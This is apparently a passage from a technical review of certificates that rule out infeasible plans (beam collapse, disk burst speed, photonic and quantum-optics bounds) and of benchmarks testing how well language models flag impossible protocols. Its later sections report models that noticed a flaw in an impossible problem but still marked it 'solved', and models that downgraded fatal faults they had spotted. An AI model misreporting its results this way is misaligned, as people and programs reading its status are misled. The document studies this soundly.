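The lower bound comes from equilibrium. If some distribution of bending moments balances the load and nowhere exceeds M_p, an ideally ductile beam will carry that load. The elastic distribution has its largest moment at the wall, 3FL/16 for a beam of length L. This reaches 100 kN·m at 133 kN, which gives a lower bound of 133 kN. A different distribution gives a higher one. If the right-hand support pushes up with 50 kN against a load of 150 kN, the moment is 50 × 2 = 100 kN·m in the middle and 50 × 4 − 150 × 2 = −100 kN·m at the wall. Neither exceeds M_p in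 magnitude, so the beam carries 150 kN. This equals the upper bound, so the collapse load is exactly 150 kN.

The mechanism alone is enough to reject a plan for 160 kN. The moment distribution proves that a plan for 145 kN is sound, which protects against rejecting it by mistake.

Yang and Wang's beams have two spans and a middle support that settles before loading. One program goes through the possible collapse mechanisms, and another finds the largest load that a permissible distribution of moments can balance. Over 132 designs, half of them overloaded, the two results differ by at most 4 parts in 10¹⁵, which is close to the computer's rounding error.

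### A speed that a disk cannot survive

The same two authors also used turbine disks, which burst if they spin too fast. Take a thin disk of constant thickness with a hole in the middle, inner radius a, outer radius b and density ρ, turning at angular speed ω. Two stresses act in it: σ_r along the radius and σ_θ, the hoop stress, around the circumference. A small piece at radius r needs an inward force to keep it on its circle. Balancing the forces on the piece gives

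d(rσ_r)/dr − σ_θ + ρω²r² = 0.

Now integrate from a to b. Nothing pulls on either edge, so rσ_r is zero at both ends and drops out:

∫σ_θ dr = ρω²(b³ − a³)/3.

Dividing by the width b − a gives the average hoop stress that the disk needs to stay in one piece:

average σ_θ = ρω²(a² + ab + b²)/3.

This follows from equilibrium alone and holds however the stress is distributed. The material enters through its yield stress Y. Under the Tresca yield rule, which limits the largest difference between the stresses acting in different directions, the hoop stress in a thin disk cannot exceed Y anywhere. Its average cannot exceed Y either, so

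ω² ≤ 3Y/[ρ(a² + ab + b²)].

The disk can reach this limit. If the hoop stress equals Y everywhere, the balance equation gives a radial stress between zero and Y, which the material can bear.

For Y = 800 MPa, ρ = 7,850 kg/m³, a = 0.05 m and b = 0.25 m, the sum a² + ab + b² is 0.0775 m², and

ω = √(3 × 8 × 10⁸ / (7,850 × 0.0775)) ≈ 1,986 radians per second,

or about 19,000 revolutions a minute (rpm). A plan to test this disk at 21,000 rpm exceeds the limit by 10.7 per cent. At that speed the average hoop stress would have to be 981 MPa in a material that yields at 800, so no equilibrium state exists. Because the stress grows with the square of the speed, a 10.7 per cent excess in speed is a 23 per cent excess in load.

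Blades make matters worse. They pull on the rim with a stress that also grows with the square of the speed. If that stress is σ_op at the operating speed ω_op, the limit given by Yang and Wang becomes

ω² = Y(1 − a/b) / [ρ(b² − a³/b)/3 + σ_op/ω_op²].

Blades that pull with 100 MPa at 12,000 rpm would lower this disk's burst speed to about 16,100 rpm.

A cruder check, which compares the highest elastic stress with the yield stress, would reject some tests that the disk would survive. In the disk without blades, the steel at the edge of the hole begins to yield at about 13,400 rpm, so this check would reject a test at 16,000 rpm. But the disk holds at that speed because the yielded zone passes load to the material further out.

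The certificate assumes the Tresca yield rule and a material that gets no stronger after it yields. The other common yield rule, von Mises, lets the hoop stress reach 1.155Y, which would raise the limit to 20,400 rpm at most, so the test at 21,000 rpm would still fail. Hardening is a more serious objection, because a steel that starts to yield at 800 MPa but reaches 1,000 MPa before it tears might survive the test. To reject the plan for a real disk, a checker should therefore use the tensile strength instead of Y.

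### A ceiling for every optical structure

Optical engineers often let a computer choose the material at each point of a fine grid. The program changes the pattern step by step until no small change improves it, but a quite different pattern might still do better. *Computational Bounds For Photonic Design* (Angeris, Vučković and Boyd, 2018) gives a bound on performance that no pattern can beat.

Let z be the list of field values on the grid, ẑ the field the engineers want and θ the list of material settings, each between 0 and θ_max. Leaving out weights, the task is to minimise the error

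½‖z − ẑ‖² subject to (A + diag(θ))z = b,

where A contains the wave equation and b the light source. The method, Lagrange duality, adds the physics to the error as a penalty, with one freely chosen multiplier in the list ν for each equation:

L(z, θ, ν) = ½‖z − ẑ‖² + νᵀ[(A + diag(θ))z − b].

For any real device the bracket is zero, so L is the device's error. For a fixed ν, g(ν) is the smallest value of L over all permitted materials and all fields, including fields that violate the wave equation. These candidates include every real device, so no real device can have an error below g(ν), which limits how well any device can perform.

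A grid with one point shows the method at work. Let the physics be (1 + θ)z = 1, with θ between 0 and 1, and let the wanted field be 2. The field can then be anything from 0.5 to 1, and the smallest possible error is ½(1 − 2)² = 0.5. For a fixed ν, the z that minimises L is 2 − (1 + θ)ν, which leaves

L = 2ν(1 + θ) − ½ν²(1 + θ)² − ν.

This curve is concave in θ, so its minimum is at θ = 0 or θ = 1. When the multiplier ν is 0.5, the values at these two points are 0.375 and 1, so no device can have an error below 0.375. When ν = 1, they are 0.5 and 1, which raises the lower bound to 0.5, the true optimum. A plan that requires an error of 0.4 is therefore impossible, but the check only detects this with ν = 1, because 0.4 is above the bound for ν = 0.5.

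In larger problems, the best material setting at every grid point is also at one end of its range when ν is fixed, which makes g easy to calculate. The search for the best ν is convex, so any local maximum is also the global maximum. Angeris and colleagues solved a case with 63,001 grid values in about eight minutes on a two-core computer. The certificate is the list ν. Anyone can put it into the formula for g to calculate the floor, which holds even if the solver stopped early or returned a poor ν.

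With many grid points, a gap usually remains between the floor and the best known design. Angeris and colleagues give the example of a search that reaches 13.1 when the floor is 12.5. A plan that requires 12 is then impossible, and one that requires 13.1 is achievable, but the checker can't decide whether 12.8 is possible. *Bounds as blueprints* (2025) points out that a large gap can mean either that the floor is too low or that a better design has yet to be found.

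The size of the gap depends on the task and on how much physics the bound retains. For a two-dimensional resonator, the lower bounds computed by Angeris and colleagues were often close to the objective values of the designs they found. The same kind of bound can be very weak if the objective depends on the field at only one point, according to *Heuristic Methods and Performance Bounds for Photonic Design* (2020). Adding logically redundant constraints can tighten the bound.

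*Physical limits on electromagnetic response* (Chao, Strekha and colleagues, 2021) reviews a version that starts from conservation of energy. The power a structure draws from incoming light must equal the power it absorbs plus the power it scatters. This balance holds for the whole structure and for every part of it, whatever its shape. A program finds the highest performance that satisfies some of these balances, ignoring the rest of the electromagnetic equations. Dropping requirements cannot lower the maximum, so the result is still an upper limit on performance.

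If the program enforces the balance only for the structure as a whole, the ceiling can be far too high. For a light source close to a structure, adding balances for separate layers lowered the ceiling by several orders of magnitude. For a device that splits light into many channels, the overall balance alone gave a minimum diameter of about a third of a wavelength, regardless of the number of channels. With local balances, the minimum diameter grew with the number of channels, as expected. In almost all the examples that Chao and colleagues review, the best computer-made designs came within a factor of ten of the ceiling.

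Newer work has narrowed the gap between designs and bounds for some tasks. Miller and Monticone (2026), in *Fundamental limits in photonics and electromagnetics*, report cases in which designs reach the bound, and others in which a search that started from the bound's solution came within a factor of two. Nobody has a general rule for when a bound will be tight. Computing time is also a problem. With standard solvers, it grows as the number of unknowns raised to the power 3.5 to 4, so doubling the unknowns multiplies the time by 11 to 16.

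Some optical limits can be calculated without a solver. Miller and Monticone derive that a lens meant to focus light from N independent directions onto the same smallest possible spot cannot have an average efficiency above 1/N. A published design with 11 directions can therefore reach at most about 9 per cent, and a plan that specifies 30 per cent is impossible.

This limit assumes a passive device whose properties stay constant and do not depend on the brightness of the light. An optical amplifier inside the device would break that assumption, so the checker should look for one before rejecting the plan. The checker could also wrongly accept a plan, because the ceilings that Chao and colleagues review don't account for manufacturing limits, such as the smallest feature a factory can make. A plan may therefore stay below the ceiling and still require a device nobody can build.

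### A quantum state that a setup cannot produce

Some specifications depend more on which parts are present than on how large anything is. In one type of quantum-optics experiment, several sources each emit a pair of photons towards two detectors, and the researchers keep only the runs in which every detector receives exactly one photon. A common goal is to produce a Greenberger–Horne–Zeilinger (GHZ) state, an entangled state in which all photons are found in the same mode (one of several distinguishable states) when measured. A six-photon GHZ state with three modes combines "all 0", "all 1" and "all 2".

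*Design of quantum optical experiments with logic artificial intelligence* (Cervera-Lierta, Krenn and Aspuru-Guzik, 2021) turns the question of whether a setup can produce such a state into a logic puzzle. Each possible source is represented by a statement that is true if the setup includes the source and false otherwise. Six detectors form 15 pairs, so if both photons from a source have the same mode and there are three modes, there are 45 possible sources. There are about 35 trillion ways to include or omit them.

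The choice of sources must satisfy two rules. For each wanted pattern, at least one set of three sources must produce it. For each unwanted pattern, the number of sets that produce it must not be exactly one, because interference can cancel a pattern only when two or more sets produce it. For example, only one set produces the unwanted pattern in which detectors 1 and 2 register mode 0, detectors 3 and 4 register mode 1, and detectors 5 and 6 register mode 2. At least one of that set's three sources must therefore be removed. There are 90 patterns of this kind, and each removal makes the wanted patterns harder to produce.

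A satisfiability solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical statements can all be true at once, showed that no choice works for six photons in three modes or for eight in four. It rules out whole groups of choices by deduction, without trying each one. Larger cases needed more memory than the researchers had.

Here too, the rules can prove only that a specification cannot be met. They ignore the strengths of the sources, so a choice that satisfies them may still fail because the unwanted patterns do not cancel exactly. A numerical search can confirm that a setup works, but its failure does not prove that none exists, because the search may have got stuck.

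Five years later, *Connectivity Bounds for GHZ Graphs* (Chandran and Gajjala, 2026) proved both results by ordinary mathematical argument for setups with at most one source per pair of detectors. A person can follow every step of this proof, but it confirms only part of the solver's result, which also covers several sources per pair. The broader conjecture, that no such setup with more than four photons can exceed two modes, remains open. A checker therefore has no general proof that eight photons in three modes are impossible, although nobody has found a setup that produces them.

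The proof may no longer apply if the plan changes slightly. If a source may emit two photons in different modes, many more sets of sources produce each pattern, which makes new cancellations possible. The proof also doesn't cover plans that use extra photons to help prepare the state, or plans that accept an approximate state. Cervera-Lierta and colleagues note that a numerical search can come close to a forbidden state by keeping the unwanted patterns faint. The certificate therefore rules out a plan for a perfect six-photon state in three modes, but a plan that requires 90 per cent fidelity (closeness to the ideal state) needs a separate calculation.

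### Shared assumptions and rounded inputs

Agreement between two programs shows that they solved the same problem, but not that it was the problem in the plan. In the beams of Yang and Wang, two different steel sections meet at the middle support. Both programs correctly take the plastic moment there from the weaker section, because both sections carry the same moment at the joint and the weaker one yields first. But the original problem text did not state this rule. A reader who used the stronger section would wrongly conclude that 14 of the 20 overloaded beams in the main set could carry their loads. The programs' results match to 15 decimal places, but the match does not reveal this ambiguity because both programs assume the same rule.

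Checking with an outside program catches only some errors. In an earlier study, *Language Models Can Notice an Impossible Engineering Problem*, Yang and Wang (2026) required two methods to agree to one part in a million and also checked the beams with OpenSees, a separate program for structural simulation. They had no outside check for the disks. OpenSees can expose a coding error, but if the user enters the strength of the weaker section, it will calculate the answer for that section. A better test for hidden assumptions is to have a second person build the model from the plan's text alone, then compare the two lists of assumptions. For their later beams, Yang and Wang stated the support rule in the problem.

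They also declared the later data exact, because rounding can change whether a design counts as feasible. The main set gives its inputs to four significant figures. When Yang and Wang let each input vary within its rounding interval, every beam overloaded by 3 per cent or less became feasible somewhere in that range, as did every disk that was too fast by 1 per cent or less. Beams overloaded by 10 per cent or more and disks too fast by 3 per cent or more stayed impossible at every combination of extreme values. For the beams, this is strong evidence but not proof, because the collapse load might peak between the extremes.

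There is no such doubt with the formula for the disk without blades, because the burst speed always rises with the yield stress and falls with the density and both radii. If the plan rounds the yield stress to the nearest 10 MPa, the density to the nearest 10 kg/m³ and the radii to the nearest centimetre, the most favourable disk has Y = 805 MPa, ρ = 7,845 kg/m³, a = 0.045 m and b = 0.245 m. That disk bursts at 19,600 rpm, so the test at 21,000 rpm remains impossible. A test at 19,300 rpm might work, although it is 1.8 per cent too fast on the printed figures, so the checker should ask for the measured radii before rejecting it.

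## How well language models judge a whole protocol

A certificate of impossibility rules out one number, but someone first has to notice which number needs checking, and a protocol can contain a hundred settings in ordinary prose. A language model can read the whole protocol in seconds, so a laboratory could ask one whether the experiment can work. *PHYSDOX*, the benchmark by Liu and colleagues that includes the radar behind a metal plate, measures how well models answer that question.

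### The test

The expert-curated set has 683 protocols for recording signals from the human body. They cover muscle activity, brain waves, blood pressure, movement, speech picked up at the throat, and breathing and heartbeat sensed by radar. Experts wrote the protocols, planted the faults and labelled 232 protocols as valid, 74 as having minor faults and 377 as having fatal ones. The annotators' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.85, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

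Liu and colleagues ran six models on this set in the spring of 2026: GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, and two versions each of DeepSeek V4 and MiMo v2.5. They prompted each model in four ways:

- a plain question, to which the model replies with a label;
- a request to reason step by step before choosing the label;
- a majority vote, in which the model answers several times and the most common label counts;
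- a question accompanied by the output of a simple rule checker.

A model that labelled a protocol fatal also had to name the kind of fault. A larger set of 5,000 protocols is used only to study trends, because MiMo v2.5 Pro, one of the tested models, wrote most of it.

### Misses and false alarms

The best of the 24 combinations of model and prompt reached a macro-F1 of 53.0 but still missed 20.2 per cent of the fatal protocols. A keyword-matching rule scored 43.0, though it had an unfair advantage because it was tuned on the correct labels.

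The score of 53.0 understates how well fatal faults are detected. Macro-F1 gives the 74 minor protocols a third of the weight, and the line between valid and minor is partly subjective, as Liu and colleagues admit. A program that found every fatal protocol and called all the others valid would score only 62.1. The table gives two error rates that are easier to interpret. Each cell shows the percentage of fatal protocols missed, followed by the percentage of valid protocols flagged.

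| Model | Plain question | Step by step | Majority vote | With rule checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 17.0 / 16.4 | 22.3 / 19.0 | 16.2 / 16.4 | 25.2 / 19.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 35.0 / 21.6 | 42.4 / 28.4 | 32.4 / 9.5 | 39.3 / 16.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 24.9 / 24.6 | 26.5 / 24.6 | 20.2 / 31.9 | 35.0 / 8.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 43.0 / 30.2 | 40.8 / 27.6 | 37.4 / 25.9 | 55.2 / 13.4 |

The two MiMo models missed 57 to 65 per cent of the fatal protocols, and Liu and colleagues left both models out of the false-alarm analysis. The other four models had an average false-alarm rate of about 21 per cent. DeepSeek V4 Pro's false-alarm rates are somewhat understated, because in three of its four settings it returned nothing for 21 to 52 of the 232 valid protocols, and these empty replies do not count as false alarms.

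GPT-5.5 with a majority vote missed the fewest fatal protocols of any combination, but it would still let about one in six through. Its false-alarm rate was below average.

Asking for step-by-step reasoning did not help much. Three of the four models in the table missed more fatally flawed protocols when they reasoned first, and two of those three also flagged more valid ones. Voting reduced misses for all four models. It also cut Claude's false alarms by more than half. DeepSeek V4 Flash flagged more valid protocols with voting, so its improvement looks more like a lower threshold for flagging than better judgement.

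The rule checker had the opposite effect on the threshold. Compared with the plain question, it lowered the average false-alarm rate from 23 to 14 per cent, although GPT-5.5's rose slightly. All four models in the table also missed more fatal protocols. The checker covers only some of the calculable limits, and the models probably took a result with no violations as clearance for the whole protocol. Anyone who combines a model with a rule checker should therefore have the model judge the protocol without seeing the checker's output, and stop the plan if either finds a violation. This can't miss more fatal protocols than the model does alone, though it may raise more false alarms.

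Labels were also right more often when all the votes agreed (79.7 per cent) than when they were split (45.7 per cent). A laboratory could therefore have a person check the protocols with split votes, but it could not treat the unanimous ones as settled, since about one in five of those labels was wrong.

The accuracy figures overstate how well the models identified faults. Liu and colleagues also gave the models protocols already known to have a fatal fault and asked which of three broad groups it belonged to: signal and sampling, perception and anatomy, or physical and hardware limits. The best accuracy was 63.9 per cent, from Claude with the rule checker. But 214 of the 377 faults were in signal and sampling, so giving that answer every time would score 56.8 per cent. Only four of the 24 combinations did better. The models did recognise many faults in the two smaller groups, which a constant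 answer would miss, so they were not simply guessing.

When a model had to both detect the fatal fault and name its group, the best result fell to 45.4 per cent. Even when told that a fault was present, models were 18.5 percentage points less accurate at classifying the faults they had failed to detect than those they had detected. A test that uses only known-bad protocols will therefore overstate how useful a model is as a reviewer.

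### Which faults get through

The next table gives recall for each kind of fatal fault, in per cent. "Average model" is the mean over all 24 combinations, and the GPT-5.5 column shows recall for the majority vote.

| Fault | Protocols | Average model | GPT-5.5 | Experts | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal weaker than the noise | 27 | 34.9 | 70.4 | 96.3 | 55.6 |
| Temperature outside the working range | 27 | 44.0 | 88.9 | 92.6 | 40.7 |
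| Promised accuracy out of reach | 27 | 47.5 | 85.2 | 100.0 | 88.9 |
| Sampling rate too low | 67 | 53.2 | 79.1 | 98.5 | 17.9 |
| Clinically unsafe | 33 | 54.0 | 78.8 | 97.0 | 90.9 |
| Sensor bandwidth too narrow | 39 | 57.8 | 87.2 | 94.8 | 12.8 |
| Converter resolution too coarse | 27 | 61.0 | 74.1 | 92.6 | 18.5 |
| Delay too long | 27 | 63.7 | 92.6 | 100.0 | 70.3 |
| Too much data for the link | 27 | 64.0 | 88.9 | 92.6 | 25.9 |
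| Sensor on the wrong part of the body | 38 | 75.0 | 86.8 | 100.0 | 92.1 |
| Power budget exceeded | 27 | 75.9 | 88.9 | 92.6 | 74.1 |
| Signal path blocked | 11 | 93.2 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 81.8 |
| All fatal faults | 377 | 58.4 | 83.8 | 96.5 | 50.9 |

Models usually notice a blocked signal path, the category of fault they catch most often. The radar protocol, which Liu and colleagues print as an example of a missed fault, belongs to this category. On average, models miss most of the protocols in which the signal is too weak for the noise or the temperature is outside the equipment's range. But models differ widely. GPT-5.5 caught 88.9 per cent of the temperature faults, close to the experts' 92.6 per cent, while Claude with the rule checker caught 44.4 per cent.

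Most rows contain only 27 protocols, so a single protocol changes the figure by almost 4 percentage points. GPT-5.5 caught 19 of 27 on weak signals, which is compatible with a true recall of about 52 to 84 per cent. The broad pattern across rows is more reliable than the order of neighbouring rows.

GPT-5.5 missed 14 of 67 protocols whose sampling rate was too low, although finding this fault often takes only one multiplication and one comparison. If the plan states the sampling rate and the signal's highest frequency, a line of code finds the fault every time. Models are more useful for extracting those two numbers from the text and for finding faults that are hard to express as a formula, such as a misplaced sensor.

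People with training did much better than the models. Two experts in biomedical sensing, who had not helped label the set, caught 96.5 per cent of the fatal protocols, and three graduate students with technical backgrounds, not necessarily in these fields, caught 93.8 per cent. GPT-5.5 caught 83.8 per cent. Two experts are a small sample, and they had the advantage of discussing their disagreements before settling on a label. But they agreed closely before any discussion (a kappa of 0.91), and the students scored almost as high, so the gap between people and GPT-5.5 is probably real.

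Non-experts caught 50.9 per cent of the flawed protocols, not far below the average model, but they missed different faults. They found few of the narrow sensor bandwidths and low sampling rates, which take technical knowledge to spot, and the models found far more. But non-experts caught 88.9 per cent of the protocols that promised unattainable accuracy, compared with 47.5 per cent for the average model. They also did much better on clinically unsafe plans. Lack of knowledge can't explain why a model that can apply the sampling theorem misses a promise that a layperson finds too good to be true.

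### Scaffold bias

Liu and colleagues attribute the misses to scaffold bias, the tendency of a model to treat a complete, professional-looking procedure as a sign that the physics is sound. The radar protocol has reference instruments, sensible filters and standard statistics. A model trained on thousands of good papers with these features may judge the protocol by them and not check whether the radar wave reaches the chest.

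Their main evidence is a ranking of the twelve faults by how much inference each one requires, which they fixed before looking at any model's results. The wording nearly reveals the most explicit faults, such as a sensor on the wrong part of the body. A reader can find the most implicit ones only by combining several statements, as when a signal turns out to be weaker than the amplifier's noise. The rank correlation between implicitness and miss rate was 0.81 (1 would mean the two orders match exactly), and it stayed at 0.76 or above whichever category they removed. According to the table, the average model missed 51 per cent of the six more implicit kinds of fault and 28 per cent of the six more explicit ones. Experts caught nearly everything in both groups, so Liu and colleagues conclude that the implicit faults are not simply harder.

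That conclusion is weaker than it sounds. The correlation fits scaffold bias, and so does the comparison with non-experts, since polish should impress them less, but neither isolates the effect of polish. A fault that is easy for an expert to spot can be hard for a model for other reasons. If finding it takes three steps of inference, the model can go wrong at any of them, even in a badly written plan. A direct test would put the same fault in a bare two-line plan and in a full protocol, then compare the miss rates.

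Liu and colleagues also read the reasoning that models wrote before passing a fatal protocol. In 54 per cent of these misses the model had overlooked the fault. In the other 46 per cent it had noticed the problem but downgraded it, treating a fatal fault as something less serious. (Written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer, so these shares are approximate.)

Overlooked and downgraded faults call for different changes to a check. Catching overlooked faults requires a better search, for example by making the model list every quantity and follow the signal from source to detector. Downgraded faults are already in the model's list of concerns, but the severity label understates them. A person who reads the list as well as the label would catch some of these, and a differently worded question might catch others.

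### How far the figures carry over

All the protocols are synthetic. An expert planted each fault, and real authors may make other mistakes, or several at once. A comparison by Li and colleagues suggests that planted faults are somewhat easier to identify. Besides their 2,000 protocols with planted errors, they collected 259 with errors made by student teams in iGEM, an international competition in synthetic biology. DeepSeek V4 Pro named the type of error correctly in 50.8 per cent of the planted cases and 43.6 per cent of the natural ones. The accuracy of their own system fell further, from 66.9 to 54.4 per cent, but it barely fell when the system could consult notes from earlier cases. The mix of error types may differ between the two collections, which could explain some of the drop.

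*PHYSDOX* also covers only one field. The faults it includes involve sensors, sampling and electronics, so a model's recall on them is weak evidence of how well it would find faults in a plan for a chemical synthesis or an optical experiment.

Excluding the "clinically unsafe" protocols, which may be physically possible, barely changes overall recall. The average model's recall rises from 58.4 to 58.8 per cent and GPT-5.5's from 83.8 to 84.3 per cent.

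The age of the models is a more serious limitation. OpenAI and Anthropic have released much stronger models since May 2026, and nobody seems to have published a rerun of the test with them. The nearest substitute is *BioPRM* (Shao, Ling and colleagues, 2026), which tested newer but smaller models on biology protocols of at most seven steps. A language model had altered about half of the 2,649 test protocols by introducing a wrong operation, material or value, or a step that needs something no earlier step has prepared.

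GPT-6 Luna caught 75.2 per cent of the altered protocols and flagged 42.8 per cent of the sound ones. Claude Sonnet 5 caught 75.5 per cent and flagged 50.0 per cent. Their F1 scores for the faulty class were 64.6 and 63.0, both below the 66.0 that a program would score by flagging every protocol. Some open models flagged far fewer protocols. Qwen3.8 Flash Next flagged only 9.5 per cent of the sound ones, but caught just half of the faulty ones.

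These false-alarm rates may be too high, because the dataset does not count a missing optional detail as an error. Flagging an unstated incubation time, for example, may be reasonable but is scored as a false alarm. Even so, a laboratory that used GPT-6 Luna to check 1,000 plans, 20 of them faulty, would catch 15 of the faulty plans and get about 419 false alarms.

Shao and colleagues trained their own checker, based on a small open model with 8 billion parameters, on 22,423 protocols. It caught 79.6 per cent of the altered protocols and flagged 9.4 per cent of the sound ones, beating both commercial models on both measures. Some of this advantage may come from learning what planted errors look like, since the same process produced the training and test errors, and the test includes no natural errors. As *PHYSDOX* would suggest, the checker was weakest at locating steps that relied on something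 not yet prepared, a fault that is not visible in the step itself. It located only 49 per cent of these steps.

This evidence doesn't establish how well the strongest current models would do on *PHYSDOX*. GPT-5.5 was well ahead of most of the others in the spring, and a model released in November could plausibly do almost as well as the graduate students. A laboratory that wants to rely on a model should test it on the kind of protocol the laboratory uses, with enough sound plans in the sample to estimate the false-alarm rate.

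### Judging a claim is a different task

Some benchmarks test the feasibility of individual claims rather than whole protocols. *MATTER-OF-FACT* (Jansen, Hassan and Wang, 2025) contains 8,400 claims about superconductors, semiconductors, batteries and aerospace materials. A language model generated the claims from 500 recent papers, in pairs of one true and one false. The tested models had to label each claim feasible or infeasible, using only knowledge from before its source paper appeared.

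The best accuracy was 72 per cent, compared with 50 for guessing. It came from Claude Sonnet 3.7, a model from early 2025, so the figure is out of date. Models did 8 to 19 points better on qualitative claims than on claims with specific numbers. Searching the earlier literature made little difference, and letting Claude write and run a small simulation lowered its accuracy from 72 to 63 per cent. The models could not reliably predict results, but when Jansen and colleagues showed them the source paper, o4-mini reached 96 per cent and Claude nearly 100.

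The test was designed to measure how well models predict results. Jansen and colleagues want to filter machine-generated hypotheses so that a fixed budget yields more discoveries, and even a mediocre filter can help with that. The version of o4-mini that searched the literature accepted 60 per cent of true claims and rejected 82 per cent of false ones. If 10 of 1,000 hypotheses were true, it would leave about 184 to test, including 6 of the true ones. The laboratory would run about four-fifths fewer experiments but miss four of the ten possible discoveries.

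*Experiments or Outcomes?* (Mohammadi, Gaur and Ferraro, 2026) used 615 of these claims to test what kind of evidence helps. Each model judged the claims alone, with short descriptions of the source paper's experiments, with short summaries of the outcomes, and with both. The study also used a second collection, REASONS, in which the literature supports every statement, so the right answer is always "feasible". The table gives accuracy in per cent.

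| Model | Claim only | With experiments | With outcomes | REASONS, claim only | REASONS, with experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 68 | 70 | 66 | 84 | 84 |
| GPT-4o | 60 | 55 | 64 | 79 | 98 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67 | 53 | 66 | 87 | 91 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64 | 57 | 66 | 77 | 91 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 65 | 57 | 66 | 88 | 93 |

On the materials claims, giving the models descriptions of the experiments lowered the accuracy of four of the five by 5 to 14 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell to 48 per cent when it was given only half of the descriptions. Mohammadi and colleagues suggest that models match the experiment to the claim by topic, without checking whether the experiment tests the claim.

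The last two columns show that the same four models became more accurate on REASONS when they saw the experiments. A possible explanation is that the experiments made them answer "feasible" more readily, which would raise accuracy on a collection where everything is feasible and lower it on one where half the claims are false. A description of a procedure, without any result, apparently made the claim look sounder. This resembles scaffold bias, since the comparison changed only the text around the claim. The study did not set out to test this, and GPT-5.1, one of the newest of the five models, did not show the effect.

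Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that outcomes tend to improve accuracy, but the effect was small, ranging from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 4 when all outcomes were shown. Accuracy remained far below the near-perfect scores with the whole paper. The summaries contained at most five outcomes of a sentence or two each, and may have left out the detail that separates a true claim from a false version of it.

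A good score on either collection would not show that a model can detect physical impossibility. One claim is that adding a little germanium to the superconductor LaRu₃Si₂ raises the temperature at which it becomes superconducting from 6.6 to 7.1 kelvin. The source paper found no such rise, so the correct label is "infeasible". Researchers had to make and measure samples to find this out, because no law of physics forbade the rise and no calculation from the plan alone could have ruled it out. Some of the false claims may break a physical law, but the labels do not distinguish these from claims that merely turned out wrong.

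Jansen and colleagues doubt that any system will score 100 per cent, because many claims can only be settled by experiment and the most valuable results are often surprising. But a stated sampling rate or burst speed can be checked without an experiment once the assumptions are fixed.

A plan to test the germanium claim can be impossible whether or not the claim is true. If the plan cools the samples with liquid nitrogen, which freezes at 63 kelvin, they will never get near 7 kelvin and none will become superconducting, with or without germanium. A model could catch or miss this problem regardless of whether it correctly predicted the paper's negative result.

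## How the question put to a model changes its verdict

A model can work out that a plan is impossible and still approve it. In 46 per cent of the misses in *PHYSDOX*, the model had noticed the fault but rated it as less serious than it was. Two experiments from October 2026 show how much this depends on the wording of the request, which they changed while keeping the physics the same.

### Noticing the flaw and still reporting "solved"

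Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language Models Can Notice an Impossible Engineering Problem Yet Still Report It as Solved*, gave 14 models 30 pairs of mechanics problems. In each pair, one problem has a solution and the other differs in a single value or assumption that makes it impossible, such as a load above a beam's collapse load. The prompt contained no warning that some problems were impossible. Every reply had to end with a machine-readable block with the numerical answers and a status of "solved" or "cannot solve". They counted a reply as a rejection if its status was "cannot solve" or it left out a required answer.

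In one pair, a beam lies on a bed that can push it up but cannot hold it down. The loads lift the left end by 3.49 mm. In the impossible version, a gauge shows that this end has moved down by 2.84 mm. GPT-6-Astra pointed out the contradiction and reported "cannot solve". Fable 5.1 also pointed it out, but solved the problem without the gauge reading and reported "solved". Sonnet 5 took the reading as confirmation that the end had stayed down, and Haiku 4.5 based its whole answer on the reading.

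Three recent Anthropic models, Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5, together missed 12 of 90 impossible problems. In 11 of these replies, the model stated the flaw, solved a corrected problem and still reported the original as "solved". The twelfth reply also stated the flaw, but its numbers didn't match any state of the beam in the problem. AI raters classified the replies, with numerical checks of the corrected problems, and no human expert has confirmed the classifications.

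Such a repair does little harm if an engineer reads the whole reply. It is natural to set aside a gauge that contradicts the mechanics, and eight of the 12 misses came from that type of problem. But a program that reads only the status would treat the problem as solved, and five of the 11 replies mentioned the repair only in the surrounding prose. The repair is even less useful for a research plan, because the corrected value appears only in the model's reply and the laboratory would still run the original plan.

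A model's skill at solving such problems only roughly predicts whether it rejects the impossible ones. GPT-5.5 solved 16 of 25 ordinary problems and rejected 28 of the 30 impossible ones, while Opus 4.8 solved 19 and rejected 7. The open model gpt-oss-120b rejected 10 impossible problems and 14 valid ones, each time because the calculation was too hard to do by hand, so its rejections don't indicate whether a problem is impossible.

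Questions that lack necessary information produce a similar gap. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, trained the open model Qwen3 on such questions. It then recognised that something was missing in 77.8 per cent of them but declined to answer only 63.6 per cent. A different training method taught models to decide first whether a question had an answer, and to stop if it had none. These models declined almost every question in which they had noticed missing information.

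Yang and Wang tried a simpler remedy that needs no training. They replaced the status "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asked the model for the type of defect and a reason. The table compares the ordinary format with the new one, in runs that started at the same time. A quota limit cut short the Sonnet 5 runs.

| Model | Pairs | Impossible problems rejected | Valid problems solved | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
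| Opus 5 | 30 | 12 → 30 | 28 → 30 | 12 → 30 |
| Opus 4.8 | 30 | 9 → 30 | 24 → 19 | 8 → 19 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 27 → 30 | 29 → 25 | 26 → 25 |
| Sonnet 5 | 16 | 0 → 15 | 11 → 7 | 0 → 7 |

Rejection rose to or near the maximum, but three of the four models solved fewer valid problems. Sonnet 5.5, which already rejected nearly everything it should, did not improve overall. Having to name a defect can also prompt a model to look for one, so the word "flawed" may not have caused the change.

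Opus 5's starting figure of 12 rejections was far below its results in three earlier runs, when it rejected 23, 26 and 29 of the same 30 problems. The prompts and the model's name had not changed. Yang and Wang cannot tell whether Anthropic had altered the model behind the name or whether three runs were too few to show its normal variation. Either way, a laboratory relying on the earlier runs would have greatly overestimated how many problems Opus 5 would reject in the next one.

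### Correct limits and wrong verdicts

A model might miss an impossible problem because it cannot calculate the limit precisely enough. To test this, Yang and Wang ran a second study with 12 models and 4,860 calls. They used only problems about collapsing beams and bursting disks, and two independent programs had calculated the limits. Each problem gave a load or speed at a known margin from the limit, between 0.01 and 30 per cent for beams and between 0.01 and 6 per cent for disks. In separate calls, the models had to calculate only the limit, with no load or speed to judge.

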